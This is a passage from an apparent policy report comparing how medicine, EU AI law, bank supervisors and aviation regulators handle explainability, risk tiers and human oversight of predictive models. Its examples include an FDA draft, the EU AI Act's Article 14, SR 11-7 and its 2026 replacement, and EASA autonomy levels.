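Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out not to work. London would therefore allow black-box models, but only for specific tasks in which tests have shown them to be accurate, a condition very close to the idea of a context of use.

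The comparison with drugs is helpful but sets a high standard. Drug companies usually have to show in trials that a medicine improves patients' health, while many model developers show only that their predictions are accurate. A model's inputs may also change when a hospital buys a new laboratory analyser, whereas a lithium tablet stays the same. London's argument therefore supports black boxes that have strong trial evidence and continued monitoring, but many black boxes lack these.

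Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue more generally in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that people can be justified in trusting a result because a reliable process produced it, even if they can't follow the process. The evidence for reliability includes validation, robustness tests, the system's track record and expert knowledge. They also note that explaining one algorithm with another only moves the problem, since people then need a reason to trust the second. FDA's definition of credibility fits this view well.

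One objection is that reliability is an average, so a doctor using a model that is right 99% of the time still doesn't know whether it is wrong about a particular patient. An unreliable explanation doesn't solve this problem either, though a well-tested confidence score may reduce it. Durán and Jongsma also accept that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what a doctor should do, because that depends on the patient's values too.

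*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) focuses on doctors making decisions about individual patients. If a heat map highlights part of a lung on an X-ray, the doctor still has to guess whether the model responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or some meaningless texture, and may assume that it responded to whatever a doctor would look for. In a similar example from Rudin, the maps explaining why a picture might show a husky and why it might show a flute looked almost the same. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough validation to such explanations, both where a model was developed and elsewhere. They object less to using explanations in development and audits.

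The 2026 cancer review reports that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in a model, lower it or leave it unchanged, so they might or might not make doctors more willing to use a good model. Experts in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed that people should promote only warranted trust in medical AI, and an explanation that makes doctors trust a poor model promotes unwarranted trust.

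In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue against requiring explanations. They write that a substantial proportion of the AI devices FDA had cleared or approved used black-box models, so in practice a requirement would mean adding explanations after the fact. Companies could comply by adding a program like SHAP, and patients might be no safer.

Rudin and these critics therefore agree that explanations added afterwards are a poor basis for decisions about individuals. They disagree about whether to use simpler models instead or test black boxes more thoroughly. The better choice depends on how much accuracy a simple model loses in a given task and how much people gain from understanding it.

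Suppose that among 100 participants who will have the reaction, a black box misses five and a points score misses eight. Suppose also that doctors can't follow the black box and catch none of its mistakes, but understand the score well enough to catch some of its mistakes. If they catch five, three reactions are still missed and the score is safer. If they catch only two, six are missed and the black box is safer. The sponsor could find the real numbers by testing doctors with each model.

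The need for an explainable model also depends on how much test data is available. The manufacturer of Drug B can show that its camera system works by weighing thousands of vials, without explaining each result. The sponsor of Drug A probably can't find enough participants before the trial to show that its model is safe for sending people home. An interpretable score would let a pharmacologist check whether each blood value in it has a plausible link to the reaction, much as the OECD asks of models for chemicals, though this would not make up for all the missing evidence. The case for an interpretable model is therefore much stronger for Drug A than for Drug B.

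## How do medicine regulators and EU law set the level of human oversight?

A pharmacologist can check an interpretable score for Drug A before the trial starts, but someone may also need to check its predictions during the trial. FDA's draft guidance for drug companies ties supervision of the model to its risk and leaves review of the outputs to the sponsor. US device law can exempt software from FDA supervision if a clinician can review the basis for its advice. The EU's draft rules for medicine manufacturing allow lighter testing of a model when an operator makes the decision. Under the EU's AI Act, people must be able to monitor and overrule high-risk systems, but they usually don't have to check every output.

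### FDA's draft for drug companies

Drug A's model rates high on the risk grid, so the sponsor should expect close questioning about its plan and evidence. But FDA's draft does not require a doctor to look at each prediction before a participant goes home.

A person reviews the model's outputs only if the sponsor chooses to include that review, from the start or as a later control. Adding a doctor to review outputs may lower the model risk and therefore the amount of institutional oversight. If the doctor then approves nearly every output, FDA has applied less scrutiny to the model and participants have gained very little from the review. The main protection against this is FDA's request that sponsors test the doctor and the model together.

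Some human duties don't depend on the model's risk. Under US manufacturing rules, a company's quality control unit is ultimately responsible for the quality of the finished drug, and FDA notes in a footnote that this applies when the company uses AI. If Drug B's camera system passed a batch of underfilled vials, the unit would be responsible. The unit doesn't have to check every image, but it needs good grounds for relying on the camera. Similarly, a company that uses AI to process side-effect reports is still responsible for meeting all the reporting rules.

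### The US exemption for decision-support software

FDA's draft doesn't address whether a model is a medical device. For software that advises clinicians, the answer depends partly on whether they can check the advice. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device, so its makers don't need FDA's permission to sell it. To be excluded, the software has to meet all four criteria below. The examples come from, or closely follow, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

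| The software must | Meets the criterion | Fails it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not take in or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from monitoring equipment | It uses a potassium result from the patient's record | It analyses the trace from a heart monitor |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | It uses a radiologist's written report | It uses genetic data with no established relevance to the advice |
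| Support or advise a health professional | It gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | It advises the patient directly |
| Let the professional independently review the basis of the advice, so as not to rely primarily on it | It shows how the patient's data match a named treatment guideline | It predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours |

The criterion about images and signals depends only on the type of input. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. Software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's findings can be exempt from FDA review, but software that finds the same abnormality in the image is subject to it.

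Explainability matters most for the criterion about independent review. FDA recommends that the maker state who should use the software and for which patients, what inputs it needs, and how the developers built and tested it. The description should be in plain language and cover the data and the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether the software suits their own patients. The output should also include anything unusual about the case, such as a missing laboratory value. FDA wants this information even if the software is complex or proprietary.

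A developer could supply most of this for a black box, and FDA mentions AI techniques among the methods a developer might describe. But FDA also thinks it helps doctors to see how the software applied its logic to a particular patient. That is easy to show when the software matches a patient to a guideline. For a neural network, the developer would probably need something like SHAP, which can mislead a doctor about how the model works. It is therefore unclear how much explanation a black box needs to qualify for the exemption, and a developer with an interpretable model has a much easier case to make.

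An explanation doesn't help a doctor who has no time to read it. FDA doesn't consider independent review possible for critical, time-sensitive decisions, partly because of automation bias. A hurried doctor may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Software that predicts a heart attack within a day is therefore regulated as a device, while software that estimates someone's general risk of heart disease can fall outside device regulation. If the sponsor of Drug A sold its model to hospitals after the drug's approval, the model would probably be a device too, because it predicts a life-threatening reaction soon after a dose.

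### The January 2026 revision

FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". A developer could avoid that classification by listing several options, even when only one made sense.

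FDA still reads the law this way. But it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and earlier treatment, or recommend either surgery or conservative care for chronic back pain. The same recommendation for back pain after an accident would still concern FDA, because the patient may need immediate treatment. FDA could reverse the new policy, since it is a decision about enforcement and not a change in the law.

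The policy removes an awkward rule, because padding a list with bad options helps no one. The risk is that the developer decides, at least at first, whether only one option is appropriate. A doctor who sees a single diagnosis may also be less likely to think of another. Cooley (2026), in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, calls the changes incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that FDA made them without asking for public comment.

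The exemption replaces FDA's institutional oversight with users' review of the software's output. The legal test is what the maker intends the software to enable, so exempt software doesn't become a device when a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading the reasons. FDA notes that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the advice, which seems too weak because the exemption depends on that review.

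The exemption also depends little on how serious a mistake would be, unless the decision is urgent. For example, FDA would not regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. If a drug sponsor used a similar model to decide who could join a trial, the decision consequence would probably be high under FDA's draft. But Congress allowed the health secretary, after notice and a comment period, to withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

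### Human review in the EU's draft Annex 22

The draft Annex 22, on AI in medicines manufacturing, also treats output review as a possible substitute, in this case for testing. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, it must include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. It must also train operators and monitor their performance, as it would for any other manual task.

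The draft then requires the company to keep records of the operator's decisions. The operator may have to review or test every output under a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

Suppose the manufacturer of Drug B has tested its camera system on only 300 vials. It might have an operator check every vial before release, with the camera's result shown on a screen. To monitor the operator, the manufacturer could put known underfilled vials on the line and count how many the operator catches when the camera has wrongly passed them. If the operator catches eight in ten without seeing the camera's result but only three in ten after seeing it, the review is too weak to make up for the limited testing. The draft doesn't prescribe this experiment, but a company would probably need something like it to show that an operator performs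 consistently.

The draft also includes institutional oversight, which *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* describes as continuous oversight of the system, with change control, performance monitoring and, "where necessary", human review. A company whose model decides alone must therefore still monitor the model, but it cannot use an operator's review to justify lighter testing.

None of this is in force. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). Many respondents wanted the rules to depend on the intended use and how critical the task is, instead of banning particular technologies such as large language models (GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* calls this a key debate). GMP Publishing reported that EMA then scheduled a workshop with outside experts for 30 June and 1 July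 2026.

European Pharmaceutical Review expected a final version in 2026 but said the timing might change. IntuitionLabs still described the text as a draft on 19 October. In early November, the committee that runs PIC/S supported setting up a group of experts on AI, according to GMP Publishing's *AI in the GMP Environment*. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but the provisions on human review may still change.

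### How the AI Act decides what is high-risk

The AI Act applies across the economy. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Among ordinary AI systems, those classed as high-risk face the strictest rules, and this classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose.

A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The list covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains that a chatbot that answers employees' general questions is unlikely to be high-risk, but a system that ranks job applicants may well be, even if it has the same conversational interface.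 An organisation that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

A system with a listed purpose can still fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. That criterion is close to FDA's idea of model influence. The provider itself assesses whether the system is high-risk, but it has to document its reasons and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment.

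Under a separate test, AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment and the AI is either the product or a safety component of it. Medical devices are assessed by a notified body, an organisation authorised to check products against EU law. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment, so it will be high-risk even if a radiologist reads every scan.

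In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, software that limits a CT scanner's radiation dose would probably be a safety component, but software that suggests appointment times would not.

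This method can give very different results from FDA's. The Act's list of products does not include medicines, so Drug B's camera system would probably not be high-risk in the EU, although FDA rates the consequence of a mistake about the vials as high. The factory would still have to follow manufacturing rules, including Annex 22 once it is final. The Act's classes are also less precise than FDA's ratings, because a model that advises a radiologist and one that replaces the radiologist can both be high-risk. That difference matters only when the provider decides what oversight the system needs.

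### What overseers must be able to do

Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains, those requirements include risk management, data governance, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Providers must therefore meet them even when people oversee the system, whereas under the draft Annex 22, having a human operator can justify lighter testing.

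The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for instance with the explanation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
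- intervene, or stop the system safely

For the scan model, a radiologist might need to know that the provider never tested it on children, see which part of an image it flagged, and be able to record a different conclusion. A stop button would be easy to build, but if it were used, radiologists would have to go back to reading all the scans. A hospital that had cut its radiology staff from ten to four because of the model would struggle to do that.

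The item on automation bias only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. A training video might meet this requirement, but awareness doesn't necessarily stop people from following wrong advice. Experiments on human reviewers give some idea of how much protection to expect.

Article 14 also requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider can build these measures into the system, for example by making it refuse poor-quality images, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of difficult scans. Risk and autonomy roughly correspond to the FDA's decision consequence and model influence, but the Act has no grid or worked examples to show how much oversight a given combination needs. The Commission's guidelines will have to supply much of that detail.

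Article 14 doesn't require a person to check each output, except under one rule for biometric identification. A hospital could in principle let a model clear scans by itself while a radiologist monitored its overall results and could step in. The rule of proportion determines whether this would be enough, and the arrangement would probably be hard to justify for a disease as serious as cancer.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to staff who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Authority matters because a junior doctor who is afraid to contradict the system is a weak safeguard. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities,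 according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

The Digital Omnibus did not change these duties, but it relaxed a more general duty on organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital could satisfy the general duty with an optional course, but it would still need competent people to oversee a high-risk model.

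An inspector can easily check that a hospital has named an overseer and that the software has an override function. Finding out whether the overseer notices errors requires an experiment, and the result may not apply to another hospital with different staff and workloads. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes this as a choice between simple checklists that may be ineffective and tests that take far more resources. If inspectors use only checklists, a company could pass an Article 14 inspection without making anyone safer.

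### Two people for biometric identification

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for this use.

Suppose a system checks 100,000 passers-by and wrongly matches 0.1% of them, or 100 people. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, a single reviewer leaves ten innocent people under suspicion. Two reviewers leave only one person under suspicion if their mistakes are unrelated. But both reviewers will see the same two similar faces for each match, and if the same ten pairs fool them both, all ten people remain under suspicion. The rule's requirement that they check "separately" should at least stop one reviewer from copying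 the other.

The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the fields where a false match can do the most harm, so the rule's value will depend heavily on how often governments use this exception.

### When the AI Act's duties start

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the purposes listed in Annex III and from August 2027 for regulated products. But the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready in time. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products, including medical devices.

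Many older systems will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A single sale before that date exempts every later copy of the same model. A company that first sells its scan model in July 2028 could keep selling that version for years without meeting Article 14, while a competitor that made major improvements to an equally old model would have to comply. This gives companies a reason not to update old models, even when updates would help patients. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

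The rules for medical devices may also become lighter before they take effect. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* explains that medical technologies remain subject to both the AI Act and the EU's device laws. But where product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can now limit the duties under the AI Act, including the human oversight duties in Article 14. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. Device makers therefore know when the oversight rules should start but not exactly what they will require.

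### One scan model under four sets of rules

A model that flags CT scans for possible lung cancer could be used as an adviser, marking suspicious scans while a radiologist still reads every scan. It could also be used as the sole decider, giving an all-clear to everyone whose scan it doesn't flag, without a radiologist looking at those scans.

None of these rules explicitly requires a radiologist to read every patient's scan, although FDA can limit a device's authorisation to use alongside a radiologist. FDA's draft for drug companies would apply if a sponsor used the model in a trial. Annex 22 does not apply to patients' scans, so its row in the table is based on a factory using a similar model to inspect vials.

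| | Adviser | Sole decider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA's draft for drug companies | The radiologist may lower the model's influence, and so its risk. The sponsor tests the radiologist and the model together. | Influence and consequence are both high, so the sponsor needs the strongest evidence and the closest supervision of the model. |
| US device law | The model is a device because it analyses images. A radiologist's ability to review its reasons doesn't earn an exemption. | The model is a device for the same reason, and it also replaces the professional's judgement. |
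| Draft Annex 22, for images of vials | If the company tests the model less, it defines the operator's responsibility, monitors the operator and keeps records. The operator may have to check every output. | The company tests the model fully and monitors it in use, with no operator to justify lighter testing. |
| EU AI Act, for new devices from 2 August 2028 | The model is high-risk if the device needs a notified body. The radiologist must be able to understand its limits and overrule it. | The model is in the same class, but its greater autonomy calls for stronger measures. Someone must be able to monitor it, reverse its decisions and stop it. |

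## How do banking and aviation regulators handle the same problem?

Banks often use one model for several jobs. A forecast of who will repay a loan can help a bank choose a mailing list, set an interest rate or refuse an application. US bank supervisors have had written guidance on model risk since 2011. Aviation regulators began to address machine learning later, but they already had strict limits on how often any critical part of an aircraft may fail.

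### US bank guidance from 2011 to 2026

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models. A bank determines each model's materiality from its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is the nature and importance of the model's task. Models used to manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements are generally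 considered riskier than others.

The bank considers materiality together with inherent risk, which rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. A more material model needs more rigorous testing, validation and monitoring. The bank may only have to identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it material.

Materiality was already an important consideration in SR 11-7, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The consultancy CRA, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), says the revision replaces most of the old guidance with an approach based on materiality.

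The new guidance also has less force than its detail suggests, because supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. In July, CRA still described that request as planned.

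### One default model for marketing and lending

Suppose a bank has a model that predicts each customer's chance of defaulting on a loan within a year. The marketing department uses it to choose 100,000 people for a letter about personal loans, at $1 a letter. Applicants still go through separate credit checks. If the model is useless, the bank wastes at most $100,000 on letters and misses some good customers.

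The lending department then starts using the model to approve loans automatically. It makes 20,000 loans of $10,000 each and loses 60% of the loan when a borrower defaults. The model predicts a default rate of 4%, but the true rate is 6%, so 400 more borrowers default than expected and the department loses an extra $2.4 million.

A bank could reasonably treat the same model as immaterial for marketing and highly material for lending. When a bank extends a model to a new use, the Federal Reserve regards it as sound practice to consider further analysis of that use and review the existing controls.

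The marketing results would be weak evidence that the model is suitable for lending. Marketing only requires the model to rank people correctly, so a model that halved every risk estimate would still pick the same names. But the bank uses the probabilities themselves to set interest rates on loans, so they must be accurate. The borrowers may also differ from the people on the mailing list, because those who answer a letter about loans probably need money more than those who throw it away.

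Before the lending model's first use, validators would normally check its design, assumptions and data, which the agencies call evaluating conceptual soundness. Later they would compare its predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis). A predicted default rate of 4% means 800 defaults among 20,000 loans. If borrowers default independently of each other, chance would rarely move that number by more than about 55, so 1,200 defaults would need another explanation, such as a bad model or a recession that hit many borrowers at once. Because the bank would see the defaults only after making the loans, it has good reason to start with fewer loans.

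### What effective challenge means

US supervisors also want "effective challenge", which means that objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to be heard. For example, an analyst might show that the bank's model for predicting loan defaults has never been tested in a recession. If the analyst works for the head of lending, whose bonus depends on the number of new loans, the bank may well ignore the finding.

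The 2026 guidance ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review, not to the bank's organisational structure. The UK is stricter, as the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, calls for separate reporting lines for validators and developers. It has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements.

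The UK rule seems the safer default for large banks. Supervisors can check reporting lines much more easily than rigour, and a validator who depends on the developer's manager has an obvious reason to be lenient. However, separate reporting lines don't make a validator competent, which partly supports the US agencies' position.

US and UK supervisors also expect a bank to validate the models it buys and monitor their results, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. If hospitals had done this with Epic's first sepsis model, they might have discovered its weaknesses much sooner.

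### Model tiers in the UK and Canada

Under SS1/23, a bank assigns each model to a tier based on the model's materiality and complexity. The tier determines how thoroughly and how often independent reviewers examine the model. Complexity can include how hard the model is to interpret or explain, so a bank that replaces a points score with a neural network may have to review the new model more thoroughly, even if the loans stay the same. The same replacement would not change FDA's ratings of influence and consequence.

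Banks don't always follow their own tiers. In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority met 21 firms to discuss AI (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe a mismatch between some firms' policies and their lists of models. For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while the list rates the same models as low. The regulator also warned that checking every six months may not be often enough for a model that keeps adjusting itself.

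OSFI, which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, has a guideline for models, *Guideline E-23*, that takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI wants each model rated by its inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, using factors that include the model's autonomy and its effect on customers. This rating determines the depth of review, the monitoring and the seniority of the person who approves the model. Residual risk, which remains after the controls, is useful for reports to senior managers, but OSFI doesn't expect it to determine the main oversight.

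Under the Canadian approach, a bank can't argue that a dangerous model needs little review because the bank has good safeguards. FDA gives sponsors more flexibility, because other evidence can reduce a model's influence and therefore its risk rating. The difference is limited, since the Canadian rating could also fall if a loan officer makes the final decision, which reduces the model's autonomy.

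### Why lenders must give reasons

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. This duty applies regardless of the model's risk to the bank.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's official commentary, requires a lender's reasons for denying credit to accurately describe the factors it actually scored, including every principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But it must list "age of automobile" if that was a real reason, even if it seems odd to the applicant.

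Regulation B allows several ways to choose the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Another is to compare the applicant with everyone who applied. Suppose a points score has a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 60 | 85 | 70 |
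| Debt compared with income | 30 | 50 | 52 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 40 | 38 |
| Age of car | 28 | 27 | 25 |
| Total | 153 | 202 | 185 |

The applicant lost the most points on payment history (25), then debt (20), when compared with applicants who barely passed. Compared with all applicants, the largest loss was on debt (22), followed by payment history (10). Either ranking is acceptable, and the same two problems appear in both.

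The subtraction works because each factor adds its own points. In a neural network, the effect of a debt may depend on income, age of car and many other inputs, so the lender needs something like SHAP to produce a list of reasons. The CFPB wrote in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It added that explanations made afterwards only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation.

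It may be difficult to tell which inputs drove a model's decision. The UK regulator's slides compare the rankings from SHAP, LIME and similar methods with the true order of importance in a set of data. The methods tend to assume that inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of financial data, and the slides conclude that they are "likely to mislead" about which inputs matter. A US lender that sends out such a ranking could be giving people the wrong reasons. This is a strong reason to use a readable model in lending, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

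The CFPB withdrew its 2022 document in May 2025, along with 66 others. The general reason it gave was a policy of not issuing guidance, and it did not question the documents' conclusions, according to *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) by the NCLC, a US consumer law centre. The duty to give reasons survived because it comes from the act and Regulation B. A revision of Regulation B took effect in July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes.

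For the bank's default model, the duty to explain a refusal begins with the lending decision. Someone who never receives the marketing letter hasn't applied for anything, so the bank has no refusal to explain, although separate rules can apply if it uses credit reports to choose recipients. If a customer asks what loans might be available and the bank replies that it would not approve one, the CFPB treats that reply as a refusal, even if the bank didn't intend it as one.

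### EASA's levels and the operational design domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, sorts AI systems by how much authority the human user keeps. The examples below use a hypothetical camera system that recognises runways.

| Level | Division of work | Runway example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | The system gathers or analyses information | It outlines the runway on a display |
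| 1B | The system supports a decision | It advises the pilot to land or to abandon the approach |
| 2A | The system acts under the user's direction | It flies the approach when told to, and the pilot can take over at any time |
| 2B | The system and the user share the task | It adjusts the approach by itself while the pilot supervises |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, with limited human intervention | It lands the aircraft, and a person steps in only after an alert |
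| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | It lands the aircraft with nobody watching |

The developer also defines an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may run. For the runway system, these might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres, a paved runway, and an approach angle close to three degrees. The training and test data have to cover these conditions. The system should also detect when it leaves them, such as when fog comes in, so the pilot can take over.

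This domain is only part of what FDA means by a context of use. It describes where and when the system works, but not which question the output answers or what other information the pilot has. EASA's level covers some of what is missing. A separate domain is useful because software can check much of it during a flight, whereas it can't easily check whether a doctor is relying too heavily on a model.

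A narrow domain makes a system easier to test but less useful. A runway system that works only in clear weather would not help pilots in fog, when they need it most. Similarly, Google's retinal system couldn't help the Thai patients whose photographs it rejected.

### Explanations and oversight at each level

EASA separates explanations for specialists from explanations for users. At every level, engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand how a system behaves and have records of what it did. Users' needs depend on the level. At Level 1A, a pilot can compare the outlined runway with the view through the window, so a clear display may be enough. At Level 1B, if the system advises against landing, the pilot needs to know why in time to act. At Level 2, the pilot also needs to know what the system is doing and who is responsible for each task.

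EASA's November 2025 slides mark some objectives as applying from Level 1 and others only from Level 2. They also move over-reliance on AI from the ethics objectives to the human factors objectives, which cover how people and machines work together. That seems right, because engineers can test human factors in a simulator.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI that month, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA says the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and is meant to support AI in the areas of aviation that the act names. It covers AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2, so it leaves out systems that act alone. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the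 general framework to particular fields of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) still presented the first text as a proposal.

### Why testing alone is not enough in aviation

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a cultural gap between machine-learning researchers, who mostly aim for good average performance, and safety engineers, who worry about rare failures that kill people.

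For large passenger aircraft, the probability of a catastrophic failure must be at most about one in a billion per flight hour. By the earlier 3/n rule of thumb, showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a failure, which is 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

Engineers therefore design the aircraft so that no single component has to be that reliable. Suppose the runway system fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a separate navigation system that fails equally rarely would catch the error. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours for each system takes about 300,000 hours, or 300 hours per aircraft in that fleet. As with the laboratory test for Drug A, the calculation no longer holds if the two systems share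 a weakness, such as the same incorrect airport map.

### What each field rates

| Framework | What it rates | What it does not settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA's draft for drug companies | Model influence and decision consequence | How many people the model affects |
| Federal Reserve | Exposure and purpose, together with inherent risk | How much a wrong refusal harms the applicant |
| Prudential Regulation Authority | Materiality and complexity | How much a wrong refusal harms the applicant |
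| OSFI | Vulnerability and materiality, including autonomy and customer impact | How to weigh these factors against each other |
| EASA | The human's authority, alongside the severity of a failure | What to require at Level 3 |

Bank supervisors handle scale better than FDA does. A bank's rating of a model rises with the size of the portfolio. Supervisors also ask banks to assess models together, because several may rely on the same faulty data. FDA's draft, by contrast, leaves open how to rate linked models.

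But US and UK bank guidance is mainly about harm to the bank. If the default model wrongly refuses 1,000 good borrowers, the bank loses some interest, while the borrowers may lose the chance to buy a home or start a business. This is probably why a separate law requires the bank to give reasons, which protects applicants even when the bank considers the model immaterial.

FDA's draft gives participants in Drug A's trial no comparable right to an explanation, although a wrong prediction could be fatal. The difference makes some sense, because a refused borrower who knows the reasons can pay off a debt and apply again, and the reasons may expose discrimination, while a participant can do little about a liver enzyme before going home. Pilots also need explanations, but they use them to decide what to do in the next few seconds.

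### Whether human review can replace evidence

Medicine regulators give the most credit for human review. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a doctor's review can lower a model's influence, and under the EU's draft Annex 22, an operator's review can justify lighter testing. Bank supervisors are more likely to want the human judgement tested too. In the UK, bank staff may adjust a model's results to offset known weaknesses, but the Prudential Regulation Authority expects an independent review of the adjustments and wants decision-makers to see the results with and without them. The bank should also analyse how well overrides perform.

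Suppose loan officers overrule the model that predicts defaults and approve 500 people it would have refused. If 3% of those borrowers default, the officers probably have information the model lacks, but if 15% default, the overrides are making the bank's decisions worse. A hospital could likewise record what happens when doctors overrule Drug A's model, although this would not reveal model errors that the doctors failed to notice.

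A lender may still have to explain a model's score when a loan officer makes the final decision. If the model refuses an application, the reasons given must come from the model. If the applicant passes the model but the officer refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses, the CFPB requires reasons from both.

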